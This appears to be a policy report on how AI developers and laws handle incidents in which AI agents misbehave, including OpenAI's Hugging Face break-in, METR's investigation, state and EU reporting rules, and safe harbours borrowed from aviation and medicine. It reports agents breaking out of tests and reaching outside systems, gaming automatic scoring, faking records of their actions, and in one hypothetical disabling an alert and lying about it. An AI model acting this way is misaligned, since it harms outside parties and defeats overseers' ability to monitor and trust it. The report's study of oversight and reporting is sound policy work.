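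The police then identified themselves. They confirmed that their website had marked the tip as spam and that it had never reached an investigator, which supports Anthropic's claim of minimal impact in this case. They also criticised the company for taking two months to report it, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) put that criticism in its opening sentence. A rater would want to know how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, because slow detection calls for better monitoring, while slow reporting calls for a deadline.

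A company that reports its failures candidly can give journalists more to criticise. On the day OpenAI published its technical report, Axios ran *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a headline about signals that OpenAI had chosen to include in the report. OpenAI also involved outside lawyers, who were helped by experts including the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often arrange investigations this way because American law may then protect some of the experts' work from disclosure in court. The arrangement is normal and doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything, but the public report may contain only part of what the experts found.

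### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI also let outside investigators visit and publish their own findings. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

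The additional visits made a large difference. After the first visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI later gave them an overlapping set of 1,196. On the third visit, they learned that a recurring word in the agents' messages was the name of an agent that was organising much of the work. They had thought it referred to a phase of a project.

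METR's findings differ from OpenAI's account in at least two ways. OpenAI says that the agents aimed to steal solutions to the test, while METR concludes that they mainly aimed to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also says that none of the agents' observed attempts to manipulate records of their actions affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR estimates that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale faked records in some places. The two statements may refer to different logs, but someone who read only OpenAI's report would not know to ask. METR did not see that report before publication, and the agreement did not include checking it.

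The agreement also left out most of what a rater needs to judge the company. It covered seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The agreed period began on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts METR reviewed were from 7 July or later. METR's findings can therefore support a verdict of model-driven deviation, but they are of little use in judging whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June or restarted them in July. OpenAI itself requested the question of whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, though the answer could shift some of the blame to the test's outside designers.

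The investigators also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR saw no sign that it had lied, but could not rule this out.

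### The right to redact

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the work. A statement on the report's front page says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. The most visible cut was to quotations from the agents' chain of thought. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others.

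Redaction with a public notice is better for readers than the veto that Anthropic held over METR's review of its August risk report. A company with a veto can stop publication, and readers may never learn that a review existed. With a notice, they at least know that something is missing. The notice's value depends on the investigators, who have to decide what counts as important and be willing to say so.

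Developers can also influence a report less formally. OpenAI commented on METR's draft, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In an unusually frank footnote, METR says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement when drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator whose access depends on an invitation will have this problem, because they may not be invited again if they are too harsh, and readers have little reason to trust a report that is too gentle.

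Access can still reveal facts the company did not know. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR.

AISI has no product to sell, which may help explain why it could name its own misjudgement within a week, but it still has a reputation to protect. It describes the incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, but the test did not uncover it. General network monitoring picked up unusual traffic afterwards. In August, AISI was still discussing the scope of an independent review with METR. On 23 October, Anthropic published its own assessment of the British incident, alongside a report that Anthropic calls independent and that appears on AISI's website. It matters who wrote that report, because a review can be independent of the model's developer without being independent of the people who ran the test.

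### Published criteria for reporting

OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing rules for its own disclosures. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (16 September 2026) sets out which examples the company will report, how it will disclose them and what each report will include. OpenAI released the voluntary framework alongside six reports covering the previous six months.

OpenAI's framework covers misalignment, so someone at OpenAI has to decide that a model misbehaved before an event qualifies, which is already a judgement about cause. An engineer could connect a test to the internet by mistake and notice in time, without the model doing anything wrong. Other labs could learn from that near miss, but it would not obviously belong in a framework about misalignment. A company that follows such a framework may therefore publish many reports of model misbehaviour but few of its own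 negligence.

The internal escalation plans that OpenAI described in the August report are more relevant to fault. The company is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. When its new monitors raise a serious alarm, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Had staff applied that standard to the alert of 27 June, they would have had to stop the test. The rule also gives a later rater something definite to check, namely whether the team paused in time.

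Anthropic issues a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months, and in October it said it was also trying to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often. Readers therefore know when to expect a document, but not which incidents it must contain or how soon the company will tell the people affected. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, mentions the company's internal protocols for escalating incidents to its leaders and reporting them to affected parties and the government. If Anthropic published these protocols, outsiders could judge whether the police in Philadelphia had to wait because somebody broke a rule or because there was no rule.

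METR has proposed that AI companies log all such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, so the published accounts are only a small selection. A log would work best if its triggers did not depend on the cause of an incident, like those in Google's handbook for outages. A lab could record every time an agent reached a system outside its test or staff let a test continue after a security alert. Under either trigger, the lab would have logged the events of 27 June before anyone had to decide whether the model or the company was to blame.

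## What the law requires AI developers to report

No law clearly required most of the labs' disclosures in 2026. But California and the EU already require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents, and New York will from January 2027. A developer can comply with most of these rules without explaining why an incident happened.

### Four sets of rules

California's law, known as SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

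1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions discussed below.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

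New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses the same four definitions. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report "serious incidents". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, explains in more detail how they can comply.

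| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From 1 January 2027 | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Voluntary, for signatories |
| Trigger | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
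| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (5 for a cybersecurity breach) |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Same as the Act |
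| Required content | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Chain of events, harm, model involved, response, root-cause analysis |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law, but officials may share it within government | Same | Officials must protect confidential information | Same as the Act |
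| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |
| Requires a cause | No | No | Not explicitly | Yes |
| Requires a judgement of fault | No | No | No | No |

In both states, developers must also notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalties in both states apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller developers that cross the computing threshold have the same duty to report.

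New York's deadline is shorter than California's and harder to postpone, because it can start before the company has formally decided that an incident occurred. But such deadlines don't help until the company notices something. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Hoefer reports that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, when a reporting deadline would not yet have started.

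### Cause, fault and model behaviour

The Code's root-cause analysis must cover the model's outputs, the factors that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A rater could use much of this to list contributing factors. The company does not have to say whether a careful developer would have done better, and signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The consultant Hennis (2026) explains in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that if filing a report looked like a confession, a company would have a strong incentive to argue that a borderline event did not qualify.

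In California and New York, a developer can complete the form without mentioning a cause. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to. Anthropic changed its assessment of its own break-ins twice within six weeks, so a report filed by California's 15-day deadline could have contained only the first assessment, that the failure was mainly operational.

The deception clause requires a developer to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the model does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the only one of the four state triggers that does not require anyone to suffer harm. It is also the closest either law comes to treating model-driven deviation as a separate category.

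For example, a lab's coding agent might switch off an alert that would have flagged its work, then write in its log that the alert crashed. The lab has to report this if it happens during ordinary work and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exemption applies if the lab set up the situation to find out whether the agent would lie about the alert. If the agent did it during a test of some other skill, such as hacking, the wording suggests the exemption does not apply, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception.

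The clause covers only some model-driven deviations, because it does not apply when a model breaches its instructions openly. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package harmed outsiders, but Anthropic's published evidence does not clearly show that the model was deceiving Anthropic to escape monitoring.

Neither state has an equivalent category for a careless developer. A lab could report that its agent had disabled an alert without mentioning that two engineers had asked for a lock on that alert months earlier. Another part of SB 53 covers the lab's own conduct by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company handles critical safety incidents and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. A rater can treat those commitments as evidence of the care the company thought necessary, and California's attorney general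 can seek a penalty if the company ignored them.

The RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. Its drafters evidently expected disputes about blame, but the incident report has no field for the evidence that would settle them.

The EU defines a serious incident by its harm, regardless of whether the model, its developer or a user caused it. The Code classifies a model copying out its own weights as one kind of cybersecurity breach. European officials who count reports by type of harm will therefore not know how many involved a model that disobeyed its instructions unless they also read the root-cause analyses.

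### The Hugging Face break-in

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the break-in by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

This is clearly right for three of the four triggers, since there were no known injuries and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to rule out because METR found small-scale faked records in some of the agents' transcripts, though it published this on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing. The exemption for evaluations does not obviously apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking.

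The state could still argue that small faked records do not demonstrate a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. It could also cite OpenAI's statement that no observed manipulation affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But the office's spokesperson did not address this clause in a later statement to Mission Local, saying only that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

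Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the break-in, and OpenAI has called for SB 53 to be stronger. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, though lawyers and analysts disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) considers the duty unclear because the attack caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and arguably infringed no fundamental rights. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI also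 signed the Code, which strengthens the case for reporting because the Code sets a specific deadline for such breaches.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act applies to the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the exemption would matter most for OpenAI's internal research model, which the company did not intend to release.

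OpenAI's other decisions show how much discretion an unclear threshold gives the company over what to report. It filed a serious-incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although Hennis finds it hard to fit that event into the legal definition. It filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The number of reports OpenAI files in Europe therefore reflects how the company interprets the law as much as how often its agents misbehave.

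The AI Office can ask for more than a company's first report contains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand documents and that companies risk fines for incomplete or misleading answers. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

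The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The answers could support or rule out a finding of developer negligence, even though the duty to report does not mention fault. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to demand documents.

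### What harm-based triggers miss

A law that requires developers to report only failures that injure someone will produce few reports if most failures are harmless. Suppose that agents across all labs break out of tests 200 times a year, and that one breakout in 500 injures someone. Regulators would receive one report every two and a half years on average. If the law also covered near misses, they would receive 200 a year and could see which safeguards kept failing.

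Whether a failure causes harm can also depend on luck. In the British government test, only a human reviewer kept an agent's malicious code out of a public software project. If the reviewer had been less careful, people might have run the code, even though the agent's conduct and the testers' precautions would have been the same. Engineers could learn the same lesson from either outcome. A harm-based trigger therefore builds a form of outcome bias into official records, because regulators never see equally bad decisions that happened to end well.

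Early reports can also lead other companies to find their own failures. Anthropic searched its test runs only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and then found break-ins dating back to January. OpenAI had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. If the law had required OpenAI to report that near miss promptly, and regulators had passed on the warning, Anthropic might have started looking weeks earlier.

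Legislators had considered requiring developers to report more incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that California's lawmakers limited a provision on hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's original bill also covered potential harm. New York later replaced that bill with the version based on California's. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-out so far has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident.

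Near misses don't trigger a report under the EU's Code, but Hennis points out that signatories must reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Signatories also use information on near misses to identify risks and update their reports on individual models. This could help the company that had the near miss, but a competitor with the same weakness may never hear about it.

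### Federal measures in 2026

No general federal law requires American AI companies to report dangerous model behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older rules that apply to some incidents. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal data. A company that discovers alarming behaviour during a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

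The federal government has mostly relied on pressure and voluntary standards. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents and quick repair of any harm. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. In early November the government was still building this process. Until the government publishes rules, companies cannot tell what "immediate" means, which incidents count or what happens if they don't report one.

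NIST, NSA and CISA published much more specific practices the day after Michael's appointment, but these are voluntary. The agencies call on developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what their agents did and analyze the root cause. They also call on developers to write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The agencies set up channels for companies to share control incidents and near misses.

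These practices treat model behaviour as its own category more clearly than any of the four sets of rules, because they define a control incident by what the agent did, not by harm. The Hugging Face break-in would very probably qualify, as would the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed. The definition does not settle whether the developer was at fault.

The voluntary practices might become binding under state law. California and New York can each let developers comply with a federal standard instead of the state's own reporting rules, if that standard is at least as strict and aims to reduce catastrophic risk. The standard can be a guidance document, and a developer that chose to comply with it but failed to do so would violate state law. It is uncertain whether the voluntary practices are strict enough to qualify, since they do not require anyone to report.

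A bill in Congress would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and three of the bill's four triggers would require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer, and loss of control. A model that broke out of a test would arguably count as loss of control, though the bill doesn't define the term.

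The FRONTIER Act would also replace the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. As introduced, it would require reports to include little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and would leave further content to later regulations. The agency receiving the reports would have no power to demand documents. Congress would hear about many more incidents than California does but might learn just as little about their causes. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

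### GovAI's proposals and the objections

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, set out the gaps in September. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting. It also points out that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons between developers. Besides a trial of safe harbours, it makes six recommendations:

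- Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
- Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to establish which company's agent was responsible.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

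The fourth recommendation would help before anyone could consider fault. After Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI took four days to realise that its own models might be responsible. During that time, neither company could have investigated the models' instructions or the design of the test.

Extending reporting rules to internal use would make less difference in California than it may seem, because SB 53 already applies to models that a company uses only internally. The law excludes more incidents because they fall below its harm threshold than because of where they happen. In Europe, the extension could settle the argument about the research exemption.

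The main practical objection to reporting near misses is that there would be too many reports. Labs run agents through hundreds of thousands of tests, and an agent that tries to get past a control and gives up may not be worth an official's time. Companies would also be unsure what to report, because the agencies define a control near-miss by a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, which is harder to recognise than an injury. Regulators could reduce both problems by requiring individual reports only when an agent gets past a control, and quarterly totals for failed attempts.

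A wider duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A lab that has to report everything it finds has a reason to search fewer transcripts, and it can truthfully say it found nothing. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file and setting standards for what they contain. GovAI's record-keeping proposal would help too, because an investigator could later check what the company would have found if it had looked. But keeping every transcript is expensive, and some will contain personal data or details of security weaknesses that a thief could use.

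Some near misses may be better shared informally. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, in which a developer might brief an agency on preliminary findings from its own tests. Companies can share such findings before they know whether anything reportable has happened. But a company that decides what to share can leave out its own mistakes. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked. OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, then sent the news to a general public inbox.

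Of the proposals, independent investigation would do the most to help establish fault. An investigator appointed under a law could examine the company's safeguards and its response to the incident, which METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded. Developers would reasonably worry about their trade secrets, and there may be too few qualified investigators, since even METR had to delegate much of its reading to a model. A regulator could start with the few most serious cases each year and publish the contributing factors without the confidential details.

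## Protecting developers who disclose

Even when the law requires a company to report incidents, the company decides how hard to look for them, whether a borderline event qualifies and how much to admit about its own mistakes. Aviation and medicine have a similar problem with pilots and nurses. They deal with it partly through safe harbours, which are legal promises of reduced or no penalty for those who report promptly and honestly. GovAI recommends that governments test safe harbours for AI developers too, to encourage early and candid reports.

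### What pilots, controllers and hospitals get

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the Aviation Safety Reporting System the next year, and soon handed the job of collecting reports to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots. If a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA, NASA removes her name from the report and sends her a dated slip proving she filed it. The FAA may not use the report against her. If the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else, such as a controller, it can still record a violation,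 but she can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence by producing the slip.

Denmark combined a similar promise with a duty to report. In 2000, the chairman of its air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members were not reporting incidents. Parliament took up the matter and changed the law, in 2001 by most accounts, although the Global Aviation Information Network dates the bill to 2002. Controllers now commit an offence if they fail to report an incident, but they cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for what they report. Breaching a reporter's confidentiality is also an offence.

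EU Regulation 376/2014, which is based on just culture, extended similar protection to aviation staff across the EU.

American hospitals have a different kind of protection, which covers the institution as well as its staff. Under a 2005 law, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, a government-approved outside body. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain that analysis or use it in court, but they can still obtain the patient's medical records, so they can sue and prove what happened.

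| | NASA's system | Danish law | EU Regulation 376/2014 | US patient-safety law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Voluntary, within 10 days to qualify for immunity | Mandatory, within 72 hours to qualify for immunity | Mandatory for listed occurrences, within 72 hours, otherwise voluntary | Voluntary |
| Recipient | NASA | Agency that handles occurrence reports | Employer or national authority | Patient safety organisation |
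| Protection | No fine or licence suspension | No prosecution or discipline based on the report | No retaliation by employers, and no proceedings over inadvertent breaches known only from the report, subject to criminal law | No use of the analysis as evidence |
| Main exclusions | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, incompetence, another violation in the past five years | Accidents, sabotage, negligence due to substance abuse | Wilful misconduct, severe disregard of an obvious risk | Original medical records, some evidence of crimes |

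### Which protection makes people report

Denmark received 980 reports in the first year under its new system, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50, so more than 900 of the 980 reports concerned other events, which controllers had apparently rarely reported before.

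These figures do not show which part of the system made the difference, because Denmark introduced the duty, the immunity and the confidentiality together. Its air traffic service also briefed controllers at length, let them report electronically and hired investigators who told controllers what had come of their reports. A culpability classification is the least likely explanation, because the Danish law has no decision tree, only a few fixed exclusions. The British Airways scheme relied on a judgement of culpability, but it also combined several changes.

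New Zealand's experience suggests that a lenient classification is not enough to encourage reporting. For four years, its Civil Aviation Authority had used just-culture principles to decide when its safety investigators could pass information to law enforcement, with recklessness as the threshold. But the Civil Aviation Act still penalised carelessness, and the authority believed this made many people in aviation hesitate to report. It had not measured the effect, but the explanation is plausible, since a pilot has little reason to rely on a regulator's leniency if the law allows the regulator to be harsher.

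Having an independent body receive reports is not enough either. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on the one for aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, reports that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined and some had left because they thought it was ineffective.

The evidence from hospitals is weaker still. In a 2018 survey of American hospitals, Marc Edwards found that most responding hospitals had adopted just culture, but fear of blame remained common among hospital staff nationally. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed research on hospital reporting systems in 2015 and found some improvements in how staff worked, but little evidence of better outcomes for patients. One possible reason is that a hospital's promise not to discipline a nurse doesn't bind a licensing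 board or a prosecutor.

### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, had to give a 75-year-old patient the sedative Versed before a scan. She typed "VE" into an automated drug cabinet but couldn't find it, because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override to search a wider range of drugs, took the first result and injected it without reading the front of the vial. The drug was vecuronium, which paralyses the body, and the patient died the next day.

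Vaught told colleagues what she had given the patient and admitted several errors. The hospital fired her, failed to make the legally required report of the error to regulators, and told the medical examiner that the patient had died of natural causes. Its settlement with the family prevents them from disclosing details of the death.

Prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019. In March 2022, a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. A state investigator testified that the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility" for the death, but his agency had pursued only the nurse.

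Marx's scheme might well have led to a different result. Vaught testified that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day, partly because a computer upgrade had caused delays, so her override looks like at-risk behaviour. Her failure to read the vial is harder to excuse, but it could still have been inadvertent. The prosecutors, however, did not have to follow Marx's scheme.

The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict criminalised honest reporting, and the American Hospital Association expected a "chilling effect". These were predictions and did not measure how many nurses stopped reporting. But nurses could see that a colleague who admitted her mistake had been convicted of a crime, while the hospital that concealed it faced no charges.

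The case also shows that the wording of an exception can determine who is protected. A safe harbour that excluded only recklessness might have protected Vaught, but one that excluded gross negligence might not have, because criminal negligence in Tennessee means a gross departure from ordinary care.

### When a company gains by disclosing

A company that considers only its own costs will disclose an incident if

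D < p × C

where D is the cost of disclosing, p the chance that somebody finds out anyway, and C the cost if they find out after the company has concealed it. The costs include fines, damages, lost customers and bad publicity. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | D | p | C | p × C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Conceal |
| Safe harbour | 6 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Disclose |
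| Negligence label on the record | 15 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Conceal |
| No protection, but better detection | 10 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | Disclose |

Without a label, the company discloses once the chance of discovery exceeds 10/40, or 0.25. If disclosure would also bring a label of "developer negligence", that chance must exceed 15/40, or 0.375. Reviewers could apply the same label to incidents that come to light in other ways, so that concealing an incident does not avoid the label. If this also adds 5 to C, the threshold falls to 15/45, or about 0.33, which is still higher than the 0.25 without a label.

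Labels could also distort the record. Suppose that "unforeseeable error" reassures customers and so reduces the cost of disclosure to 7. With a 0.2 chance of discovery, companies that expect this label will disclose, but those that expect "developer negligence" will not. The database would then fill with unforeseeable errors, and its readers might conclude that developers are seldom careless.

The chance of discovery varies greatly between incidents. When agents break into another company's systems, the victim may notice. Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that independent researchers found some of the year's breakouts before the companies disclosed them. But if a model disables a monitor inside its developer's own network, outsiders may have only a 1 in 20 chance of hearing about it. At those odds, even with a safe harbour that reduces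 D to 6, the company would disclose only if C exceeded 120. For such incidents, inspecting logs and protecting employees who speak up may do more than immunity.

The model leaves out conscience and the value of a reputation for honesty, which may help explain why Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip. But disclosure can hurt a developer even when no court penalizes it. Anthropic also told the government about its model's visa applications, none of which officials had processed. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident spurred the White House task force's first action. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning may make concealment riskier, but another lab could also conclude that reporting a harmless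 incident brings trouble.

### How a label could be used in court

In a negligence suit, the claimant has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, so a company that labels its own conduct "developer negligence" has given the claimant useful evidence. The label would not settle the case, because the court applies its own standard of care. A label from outside reviewers may be harder to get into evidence, but the claimant's lawyers would learn from it which documents to request. Those documents could hurt the company's defense more than the label, especially if they include a dated warning that the company ignored.

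Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, and often the claimant need not prove negligence, so "model-driven deviation" is a poor defence. It may help the claimant, because it amounts to a finding that the product did not behave as its maker intended.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. One defence lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. "Unforeseeable error" is easier to satisfy, because reviewers ask what a careful developer could have anticipated, while the defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, whatever the manufacturer knew. If a little-known laboratory had published a test that revealed the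 defect, reviewers might still call the error unforeseeable, but the defence could fail. Member states can also restrict the defence. The directive compensates only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face would have to use other law.

Investors could sue as well. Suppose a lab tells them that it isolates all its hacking tests from the internet, but writes in its incident records that its own negligence left a connection open. The investors could argue that the lab misled them. In an ordinary American securities-fraud suit, they would also have to show that the false statement was important and that the lab made it knowingly or recklessly. The rules are stricter for share-offering documents, where a company can be liable for an important misstatement even if it didn't intend to deceive. This is a practical concern for Anthropic, which filed for an initial public offering in October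 2026, according to Hoefer's article.

A regulator could use a label as a lead for an investigation, or compare the finding with the safety measures the company had publicly promised. Two findings of negligence for the same failure would look much worse than one. Labels can also help a company, since an independent finding of "known risk, reasonable care taken" is better evidence than its own assurance, but the company does not know which label it will get when it decides whether to report.

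### What differs for AI

Wei and Heim set out seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make:

- whether it serves learning or accountability
- who submits and receives reports
- whether it covers safety, rights or security incidents
- whether it covers only actual harm or also near misses and hazards
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
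- what the recipient does with a report

They used this framework to compare systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few systems served both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite choices. Companies usually have to report severe harm to a regulator, while near misses more often go into voluntary systems. Near misses are also far more common than severe harm. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm.

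NASA's system is often proposed as a model for AI, but Wei and Heim doubt it would transfer easily. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. If an AI regulator worked as closely with developers as the FAA does with airlines, the relationship could also look like regulatory capture.

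Aviation and AI reporting differ most in who reports. A pilot who writes to NASA is protecting her own licence and doesn't need her airline's agreement. After an AI incident, the company usually owns the relevant logs and decides whether to release them. Anonymity is also much harder. Removing a pilot's name hides her among many thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A report that 1,200 agents used an internal software service to reach the internet would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the news. If the recipient removed enough detail to prevent this, engineers at other labs might learn little from the rest.

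Labs already share some information with one another. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A flaw that let agents escape a test might qualify, but the agreement does not obviously cover a manager's decision to restart the test after an alarm.

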